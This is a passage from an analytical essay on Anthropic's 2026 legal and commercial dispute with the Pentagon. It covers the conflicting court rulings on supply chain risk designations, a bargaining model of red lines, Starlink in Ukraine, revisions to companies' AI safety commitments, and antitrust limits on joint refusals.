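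The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the department had acted because the company refused a term the department saw as essential, not because the company supports AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion, although that chance came after the designation had taken effect. Anthropic did not tell the court until 4 June that it had received the department's decision on reconsideration.

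### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson read the statute more narrowly, as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In her view, the statute's history concerns hostile states, which differ from a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

The majority has the better argument on who can pose a risk, since Section 4713 covers "any person". Henderson is more persuasive on what counts as manipulation. Courts often interpret a general word in a list by the words around it, and "manipulate" appears alongside sabotage and data theft, which suggests something done without the customer's knowledge. A restriction that the customer knows about and can test for before installing the model does not fit that meaning well.

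### Where the rulings conflict

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the statute covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary (Section 3252) | Manipulation by any person (Section 4713) |
| Openly refusing a contract term | Not a supply chain risk | Can support a finding of risk if the supplier also builds restrictions into the model |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
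| Notice to Anthropic | Required beforehand, since the government showed no urgency | Prompt notice and a fair chance to respond were enough |

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case, because the law it was applying did not require a bad motive. Lin's finding on remote access can also stand, because a company that cannot access a deployed model can still decide what its next model will refuse to do.

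The courts' views of the Pentagon's motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, in the same dispute, but the two courts disagree about why he acted. Lin held that the Section 3252 designation was retaliation, and it was a procurement measure much like the one the Washington judges upheld. Her finding therefore did not rest only on the social media posts and the ban on commercial dealings, which the Washington judges were not reviewing.

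The disagreement over notice is narrower, because both statutes and the Constitution allow the government to act first in an emergency. The Washington judges had stressed in April that the country was at war, which is a serious reason for speed. But the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, so it is hard to believe that it couldn't wait a few days for Anthropic's reply.

For other suppliers, the Washington appeals court's ruling matters more than the trial judge's. A trial judge's decision binds the parties but no other judge, while an appeals court's published decision binds later panels of the same court. Under the 2018 Act, challenges to Section 4713 exclusions go to the Washington court. An administration that wanted to exclude another developer would therefore be on safer legal ground if it used Section 4713 and didn't comment on the company's politics.

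### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Constantin, it argues that the panel let the department act without any process before the designation, despite straightforward evidence of retaliation. The process argument looks stronger. Full courts rehear cases partly to keep their decisions consistent, and the same court's Hesai ruling required notice first. But full courts grant few such requests. The government opposed this one in November, Foretek reported, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing mid-month.

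The government appealed the March injunction in California to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to challenge Lin's final judgment too. Lin refused to delay her permanent injunction by even seven days. If an appeals court overturned her judgment, restoring the Section 3252 designation would change little, since the Pentagon can already exclude Claude under Section 4713. Restoring Trump's order would harm Anthropic much more, because it would close every civilian agency to the company.

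Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It may not enforce the Section 3252 designation or the ban on commercial dealings, and the agencies covered by Lin's judgment may not carry out Trump's order. If Anthropic wins on rehearing, contractors could use Claude in that work again, but the win would not restore the Pentagon's own business with the company. By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other developers, according to its chief technology officer.

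### What a supplier may say, refuse and lose

A supplier may criticise the Pentagon in public, even about a contract it is still negotiating. Lin held this directly, and the Washington majority upheld the designation on the ground that the department had acted for another reason. The protection is least useful to a company that refuses the term it criticises, because the government can say it punished the refusal rather than the criticism. Anthropic's long record of security clearances and satisfied customers helped it in California, as did the officials who then put their anger in writing. The next company would have much less evidence if officials were more careful about what they wrote.

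A supplier may also refuse a term, since neither court held that Anthropic had to accept the Pentagon's. But the department can now treat a refusal as evidence of how the supplier will design its product, which is awkward for developers that rely on technical safeguards. Unlike a red line that exists only in a contract, a filter that blocks forbidden requests can make a model stop working during an operation, the kind of built-in restriction that worried the majority.

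OpenAI runs its own safety software for the Pentagon, so it could face this problem if it and the Pentagon later disagreed about what the software should block. OpenAI would be more exposed than Anthropic was, because it really can change how its system responds while the military is using it.

Under the Section 4713 designation alone, a supplier loses its Pentagon contracts and its sales to contractors for Pentagon work. In the California case, Anthropic estimated that all the measures together would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That estimate covers more than the designation that survived.

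The damage extended beyond military customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

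Anthropic was large enough to pay for two lawsuits and wait the nearly seven months between the designation and the D.C. Circuit's ruling. A small company that sells mainly to the military might not survive that wait, even if it won in the end.

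## Bargaining power between developers and governments

Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms and then spend months in court. A smaller developer might have given in, and a government with fewer alternative suppliers might have accepted the two exceptions. A simple bargaining model helps separate how much a refusal hurts the company from how much it hurts the government, and this dispute has produced enough figures to test the model.

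### When a company refuses and a government insists

Suppose a government asks a company to drop a red line. If the company refuses, it loses the contract, which is worth V. The government may also impose sanctions that would cost the company L. But officials may not carry out the threat, or a court may block it, so the company has to multiply L by q, the chance that the sanctions take effect and last. On average, then, refusing costs V + qL. The company refuses if it values the red line, for moral or commercial reasons, at more than this:

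value of the red line > V + qL

The government weighs what it would lose by accepting the restriction, such as operations it has to give up, against the difficulty of switching to another supplier. Switching means testing and accrediting the replacement, rebuilding software around it, retraining staff and putting up with anything it does worse. The government insists on removing the restriction if accepting it would be worse than switching.

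Each side's strength depends on its outside option, which is what it would get without a deal. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash set out a few conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and proved that only one deal satisfies them, the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. When the parties are dividing money, each gets its outside option plus half of whatever is left. For example, suppose a contract creates $60 million of value, the company could earn $20 million elsewhere, and the government could get $10 million of value from another supplier. That leaves $30 million to split, so the company gets $35 million and the government $25 million. If the company's product stays the same but a better rival appears, offering the government $30 million of value, only $10 million is left to split. The company's share then falls to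 $25 million and the government's rises to $35 million.

A party can also gain by making failure to agree worse for the other side, an idea Nash added to his theory in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Sanctions do this by leaving the company worse off if it refuses a deal, though they don't give the government a better supplier.

A threat only works if the other side believes it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to back down, because the other side must then accept the terms or go without a deal. Amodei did something like this when he wrote publicly that Anthropic could not in good conscience agree, since he would have lost the trust of staff and customers if he had then backed down. Hegseth's deadline put similar pressure on the Pentagon. If both sides commit themselves this way, they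 can lose a deal that each would have preferred to no deal.

The figures in the table below are invented. In every row the contract is worth $100 million, the sanctions would cost the company $1 billion, the company values its red line at $500 million, and the restriction costs the government $80 million.

| Chance that sanctions last | Company's cost of refusing | Government's cost of switching | Result |
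|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $300 million | $150 million | The government accepts the red line |
| 20% | $300 million | $50 million | The two sides part |
| 60% | $700 million | $50 million | The company drops the red line |
| 60% | $700 million | $150 million | Each would rather give way than part, so the more convincing commitment wins |

Doubling the value of the contract would add $100 million to the cost of refusing, while raising the chance of lasting sanctions from 20% to 60% would add $400 million. Court rulings therefore matter a great deal to a company's bargaining position, because a ruling that blocks sanctions makes refusing cheaper even if it doesn't oblige the government to buy anything.

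### What refusing could have cost Anthropic

The Pentagon contract was a very small part of Anthropic's business. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho compare the contract's $200 million ceiling with the $14 billion run-rate revenue (annual revenue estimated from current sales) that the company announced on 12 February 2026, two weeks before it refused. The ceiling is about 1.4% of that revenue, but this overstates the contract's importance because the ceiling covers several years and the run rate only one. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount evenly over two years, the share would have been 0.7%.

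Losing the contract was therefore a minor cost, and the decision depended on the sanctions. Anthropic estimated in court that all the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If the loss was $3 billion and Anthropic gave the sanctions an even chance of lasting, the expected cost of refusing would have been about $1.7 billion, with the contract making up only 12% of that. A company that refused on those figures would have to value its red lines at more than $1.7 billion.

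However, nobody outside Anthropic knows what figures its managers had in mind, and the company made its estimate in a lawsuit, where it needed to show serious harm. We also can't directly observe how much Anthropic values its red lines. We can only infer from its refusal that it valued them highly, so the refusal can't also serve as evidence that the model is right. The model is more useful for showing which changes would have led to a different decision.

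Amodei also refused before he knew the full extent of the punishment. Officials had threatened to use the designation and the Defense Production Act, but Hegseth didn't announce his ban on all commercial dealings until the day after the refusal. That ban could have done far more damage than the designation. According to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through Amazon and Google, which supply the Pentagon. Both companies also provide Anthropic with computing power, so if they had obeyed Hegseth, Anthropic would have had trouble training new models or serving its remaining customers.

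The ban had no basis in law, so it was unlikely to last. But even a 5% chance of losing 47% of a $14 billion run rate is an expected loss of about $330 million a year, more than the whole Pentagon contract. A government can therefore put real pressure on a company with a threat that would probably fail in court.

### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

Trump claimed that the government had nothing to lose by switching. In the February post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, he wrote "We don't need it, we don't want it" and ruled out doing business with Anthropic again. Yet he gave the Pentagon until late August to stop using Claude, and the BBC's sources said the military was still using it in Maven weeks after that. Shortly afterward, the Pentagon said it had stopped.

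This suggests that switching was difficult but possible. The delay is an imperfect measure of the difficulty because Judge Lin had suspended Trump's order in March and the department was fighting a war, a bad time to replace software analysts relied on. Most of the work moved fairly quickly. Officials said in September that about 90% of classified AI work had already gone to other developers. Software like Maven is harder to move because its builders have tested and adjusted each step to suit a particular model's behavior.

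Businesses are also vulnerable to losing an AI supplier. In a survey of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day, ITPro reports. Zapier stands to gain from such worries because it sells software that connects different companies' products. But Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams which had planned for a supplier to disappear "barely noticed" when Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models in June.

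The Pentagon has now done much of this planning. By May it had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, and it has experience of moving from one developer to another. It will find it easier to replace a developer that draws a red line next year, and open models, which a government can run without the developer's continuing help, could make switching easier still. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have weakened the bargaining position of the next company to refuse.

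The Pentagon's gain from insisting is harder to identify. If it wanted neither of the disputed uses, then under the model it would have kept its existing supplier. It may have worried that exceptions for one supplier would encourage others to ask for their own, but within days it accepted OpenAI's clause on purchased data. The burden of the restrictions alone doesn't explain why it would not settle with Anthropic.

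### Revenue after the sanctions

Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in the months after the refusal, reaching $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third, according to the amended prospectus summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The nine-month total was $33.24 billion, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. By 31 October the run rate had reached $81 billion, almost six times the February figure, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 in September.

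These figures rule out the idea that the dispute frightened off business customers in general. They don't show that Anthropic's forecast in court was wrong, because a fast-growing company can still earn less than it would have without sanctions, and Lin's injunction had stopped most of the sanctions within a month. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, but this seems to have been caused by computing costs, which rose by about $5 billion.

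The refusal also attracted some users. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, and Harris and Cho cite reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI signed with the Pentagon. A company deciding whether to refuse should subtract gains like these from its expected losses. The gains were probably small for Anthropic, which depends mainly on business customers, but could matter more to a developer that sells mostly to the public.

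According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the designation and Trump's order, and that something like June's export controls could happen again. Companies have good reason to list every serious risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning is weak evidence of how large a loss Anthropic expects.

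### The November share listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, less than two months after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation. Anthropic (2026) reported that it and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion before fees. Of this, $91.6 billion went to the company. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

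Press reports valued Anthropic at anything from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion because they used different share counts and share prices. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only shares already issued, and about $1.5 trillion including shares it may have to issue later, for example to employees, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The $2 trillion figure uses the larger share count and the first day's opening price of $111.50.

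Investors were willing to pay a very high price for Anthropic, which the Pentagon officially considers a supply chain risk. They may have thought the designation would cost the company little, or expected growth to outweigh the cost. The private purchases are more revealing because the buyers include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all signed agreements with the Pentagon in May. These companies are unlikely to have bought the shares if they expected a ban on dealing with Anthropic to return.

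At Anthropic's listing, Amodei said that the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure" and that its stronger finances strengthened its resolve (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The voting rules make this pledge more credible. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. A government that drove down the share price therefore could not count on angry shareholders to force a change of policy. In Schelling's terms, the founders also cannot easily use shareholder pressure as an excuse to back down.

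Amodei is right that the money makes it easier to turn down a contract. A contract capped at $200 million is about 0.25% of the October run rate. But the possible loss from sanctions has grown along with the company. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company must pay for much of this capacity even if it doesn't use it.

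Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it could pay its bills for the next year, though not for long after that, even if sales fell sharply. A procurement ban would hardly affect its ability to pay, but export controls that kept its best models off the market for a year might reduce it.

### The civilian agreement and Mythos

The US government signed a new purchasing agreement with Anthropic eight months after Trump wrote that it would never do business with the company again. Business Today reports that the deal, announced on 27 October, gives public bodies 40% off Claude when they pay by usage. It covers all three branches of the federal government as well as state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and includes systems for sensitive but unclassified work. It followed an offer of $1 per user that was due to expire at the end of October.

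Anthropic estimates that the agreement could save the US government $1 billion. If those savings come entirely from the 40% discount, the company expects usage worth $2.5 billion at list prices, for which agencies would pay $1.5 billion, more than seven times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract. But agencies have not promised to spend anything and can stop buying at any time, so although the agreement brings Anthropic customers, it gives the company very little leverage over them.

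Anthropic also says that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, and that use in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. Nobody has independently verified these figures. If they are roughly right, Trump's order did little lasting damage to Anthropic's civilian business, although the agencies could return only because Lin had blocked the order.

The bargaining model explains this well. Most civilian agencies have no use for autonomous weapons, so a red line against such weapons doesn't restrict them, and they have no reason to pay to switch developers. The red line on surveillance could still cause conflict with civilian agencies that investigate crime or enforce immigration law, because some of them may want to analyse large amounts of data about people in the United States.

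Anthropic's Mythos models gave the government another reason to keep dealing with the company. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic described the June release of its successor, Mythos 5, as a collaboration with the government. Officials who want to find flaws in American systems before an enemy does would struggle to replace such a model, at least until a rival developer matched it.

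The same abilities led the government to impose June's export controls. An unusually capable model therefore strengthens a developer's position as a supplier but also gives the state a stronger reason to control it. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that he expected the two sides to make up within 48 hours and have the same fight again six weeks later. The controls lasted another two weeks, but he was right that a settlement would not stop the government from using the same power again.

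### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's dealings with Elon Musk's company SpaceX are an example of a supplier having more bargaining power than a state. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian troops came to depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, for communications and for flying drones. No other service could offer comparable coverage with so many cheap, portable terminals.

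In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Starlink did not work there, so Ukrainian officials asked Musk to extend coverage. He refused, later saying that this would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage, but Isaacson corrected this after publication.

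A more serious allegation is that Musk cut off coverage Ukraine already had. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had ordered engineers to cut Starlink in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in the same month as the Sevastopol operation. Troops lost contact with one another and with their drones, according to the report, which SpaceX called inaccurate. If the report is true, one executive interrupted a state's military operation on its own territory without its consent.

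Ukraine had almost no leverage over Musk because it was a small customer, could not impose sanctions that would hurt an American company, and could not replace Starlink in the middle of a war. In the model, V and qL were both close to zero for SpaceX, while Ukraine's switching cost was very high. The two sides also disagreed about little beyond the particular operations, since Musk had supplied Starlink to help Ukraine.

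Paying for Starlink did not end Ukraine's dependence on SpaceX. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but added that he would never do so. Radosław Sikorski, the Polish foreign minister, replied that Poland was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable, and Musk told him that there was no substitute.

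The United States had much more bargaining power over SpaceX than Ukraine did. Musk said that US sanctions on Crimea had also been an obstacle to extending coverage, and that he would have followed an order from the president. SpaceX needs US launch licences and earns far more from US government contracts than it could from Ukraine. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. SpaceX could not easily ignore the Pentagon as a customer, but the arrangement also made Ukraine more dependent on the United States.

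Starlink gives the Pentagon its best reason to fear relying on a supplier with its own views about a war. But SpaceX runs the network and can change its coverage while troops are using it, whereas Anthropic has sworn that it cannot alter or shut down a model on classified systems. A state worried about another Sevastopol should pay most attention to services that the supplier controls day to day. OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement is closer to Starlink in this respect than Claude Gov is.

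### Ideology, reputation and divided governments

The bargaining model treats each side as a single actor that weighs what it could lose, which leaves out much of what drove the dispute. In a February post, Trump called Anthropic's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs" who had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the department. A president who enjoys punishing a political opponent may do so even when it costs the government money. Officials who feel insulted may also reject a term they would accept from someone else, which would help explain why OpenAI got its surveillance clause days after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

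Personal contact can also continue during a dispute. Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March that they were very close to a deal, after the two men had spent weeks criticising each other's positions. Trump had Amodei to dinner in September while their lawyers were still in court. Neither contact ended the dispute, but relations between a few people clearly affected which deals were possible, and the model does not include them.

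Reputation is easier to include, at least in principle. Punishing Anthropic could benefit the Pentagon even if it lost a good supplier, because other developers were watching and the next one might give in sooner. Linthicum thought that June's controls could make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model. Punishment could also hurt the Pentagon's reputation, since a company that expects to be punished for disagreeing may charge more or avoid military work. Anthropic had staff and customers who had chosen it partly because of its promises. These effects all change what each side stands to gain or lose, but nobody can measure them well enough to say by how much.

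The government was also divided. By the autumn the Pentagon was defending Anthropic's exclusion in court while the General Services Administration was negotiating a discount on Claude for the rest of the government. The Commerce Department had restricted the company's best models and then lifted the restrictions. Each agency had its own needs and its own alternatives to Claude, and none had to bear the full consequences of what the others did. A company dealing with a divided government can lose one agency's business and keep the rest, unless the president orders every agency to stop using its products and the courts allow the order.

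## Why companies revise their commitments and what holds them to their word

A company can drop a red line without any government forcing it to. Because the company wrote the rule, it can usually change it by publishing a new version. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all loosened important commitments since the start of 2024.

### Google and OpenAI loosen their military rules

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees protested, and in June 2018 the company said it would let the contract lapse and published AI principles. It promised not to build weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It kept the option of working with militaries in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

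Google deleted both promises in February 2025, less than seven years after making them, and replaced them with a general commitment to international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but it still forbade customers to develop weapons or harm people with its models. It said some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency, fitted its mission. Eighteen months later it held one of the Pentagon's $200 million contracts.

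Neither company needed anyone else's consent to change its policy, but OpenAI's change is easier to defend than Google's. Its old ban on all military use would have stopped an army hospital from summarising its records, and OpenAI kept its clause on weapons. Google gave up a narrow promise about the uses that had worried its staff most.

### Anthropic ends its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from its own models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training"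 if safety work fell behind.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that requirement. Hegseth met Amodei the same day, and NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reported the two events together. The evidence that they were connected is thin. The policy does not cover what the military may do with Claude, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of its safety goals, dates one of the goals accompanying the new version to 19 February, five days before the meeting.

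Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but its tests often gave no clear answer. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but the results don't show that it is high either. By the time a longer laboratory trial finishes, stronger models are available. The federal government had also done little about AI safety. Finally, some safeguards that later levels might need are beyond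 any single company. For example, a RAND report described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, and the second includes much stronger security against theft by states. Anthropic chose this approach over defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, which it thought would defeat the purpose of the policy.

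Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model it has developed, it will hold the model back until it has made a strong case that the risk is contained or has lost its lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. To apply either condition, Anthropic needs to know a good deal about its rivals' unreleased models or private safeguards, and it concedes that it will often lack this information. Because several developers are close together at the frontier, neither condition is likely to be met often.

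*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, argues that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a public outcry. Williams and Freund expect less reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but explains why it is proceeding anyway. They also worry that other developers, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken those frameworks without adding anything in return.

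But the old pledge was weaker than many people believed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it do so if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, says the company could always revise the policy but admits that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct that impression. They conclude that an honest revision is better than a promise the company would not have kept, though they would have liked more unconditional commitments, such as minimum spending on safety.

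The new policy relies heavily on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic must have a risk report reviewed externally only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable, and its own executives, board and trustees decide whether a report has left out too much.

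The argument about competitors does not explain everything Anthropic did that week. On 26 February, two days after the rewrite, Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, although other developers were willing to supply it. If a promise is pointless when rivals won't match it, that refusal was pointless too. One difference is that the Pentagon contract was a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, while a long pause in training could have made the company lose its place at the frontier. The promises also had different aims. The pause was meant to reduce the danger from AI as a whole, which depends on what every developer does. A red line also keeps a company from taking part in something it thinks is wrong, which the company can do whether or not its rivals join it.

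Anthropic's behaviour since then is mixed evidence. It had aimed to build, by January 2027, an automated method that could find ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. In October it reported success, based on its own comparison. A company may also slow down without having promised to. At the end of November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although its policy no longer contained a general pledge to pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

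### The 2023 White House commitments

Researchers have systematically tested one set of voluntary commitments. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight promises about safety testing, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems, and scores each of the 16 companies on every question, for a total of 480 scores.

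A company got a point for an item only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item required. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed two months later.

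Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The study's abstract gives an average of 17% and its text gives 23%, only because Palantir gets zero on this commitment in one part of the paper and full marks in another. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated images and sound, is inflated because half the companies had no models that make either and got the points automatically.

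The method measures disclosure rather than compliance. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. Companies have good reasons not to disclose security work in particular. A company may also get credit for a commitment it has not kept, since the researchers accepted companies' own documents and excluded leaks and press reports. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

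The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies advertise that anyway. The early signatories may have scored well because they were already doing what the commitments described, the explanation Wang and colleagues favour. To isolate the effect of a promise, researchers would need records of what each company did before signing, or comparable companies that never signed.

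The 2023 commitments also contain nothing about military customers. A high score is some evidence that a company documents its safety work, but not that it would keep a red line that a government wanted removed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them and require companies to publish evidence, for instance in a report six months after signing.

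### When a rival takes the contract

Even a company that keeps its word may achieve little if the customer can buy the same thing elsewhere. After Google left Project Maven under pressure from its staff, the programme continued and Palantir took over much of the work. The military reportedly used Claude against Iran within Palantir's Maven software. The Pentagon found an alternative to Anthropic faster, signing an agreement with OpenAI on the day of Anthropic's deadline.

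A government that wants a forbidden use needs only one capable supplier to agree. Suppose each supplier independently has a 0.8 probability of refusing. The probability that all of them refuse is then 0.33 for five suppliers and 0.17 for eight, the number with Pentagon agreements in May. For eight suppliers to have an even chance of all refusing, each would need a probability of about 0.92.

In practice, companies' decisions are correlated, because they face the same officials, hire from the same small group of researchers and read the same news. Suppose that public opinion favours refusal half the time, and that each supplier holds to its commitment with probability 0.95 when it does and 0.65 when it doesn't. The average is still 0.8, but the suppliers are now more likely to all hold or all give in.

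| Number of suppliers | Chance that all hold, deciding independently | Chance that all hold, with shared conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

Shared conditions double the chance that all eight suppliers refuse, though the government still finds a willing one about two times in three. Suppliers also respond to one another's decisions. The last one can charge a high price when most have refused, and once any supplier agrees, the others have less reason to refuse because the government will get the model anyway. Punishing the first supplier to refuse strengthens both effects.

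A company's refusal can still matter when the government can turn to another developer. The replacement may be worse, and the Pentagon needed months to move its work off Claude. A refusal can also delay a use long enough for Congress or the public to notice it. But refusals matter less as more developers reach a similar standard, and they matter least for simple tasks that many models can do.

### Whether developers may refuse together

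Developers could respond to substitution by agreeing that none of them will permit a certain use. In the United States, such an agreement could break the Sherman Act, the main competition law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A classic example is competitors agreeing not to deal with a customer.

The Supreme Court decided a similar dispute in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held that the agreement was automatically illegal, however good the cause, because competitors were acting together to raise their own pay.

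AI developers who agreed on a red line would not be asking for more money, so a court would probably weigh the agreement's effects rather than condemn it automatically. The developers could cite *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Supreme Court protected a boycott by Black residents of a Mississippi county who wanted equal treatment. But those residents were customers with a political demand, whereas the developers would be rival sellers agreeing on their terms of sale. The developers also could not rely on safety alone. In a 1978 case, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied that competition law does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful.

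The law on a joint red line is therefore unsettled, and a company's lawyers would probably advise against testing it. A company that lost in court could owe triple damages, and the Justice Department, which enforces the Act, is part of the government the companies would be refusing.

Some forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Each company may decide for itself to refuse, even if it knows that the others have refused. Companies may also lobby Congress together for a law that binds all of them. The Defense Production Act provides an antitrust defence for agreements between competitors that serve national defence, but only if the government has approved them, so companies can't use it to resist the Pentagon.

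### Employees

Google's staff had an unusually strong position in 2018 because Project Maven was a small contract, the company badly needed AI researchers, and those researchers could easily find work elsewhere. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against Maven and around a dozen resigned. This is the clearest case of employees changing a developer's military policy, and the principles they won lasted until 2025.

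Protests at Google have since become riskier. In April 2024 the company fired dozens of workers after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract.

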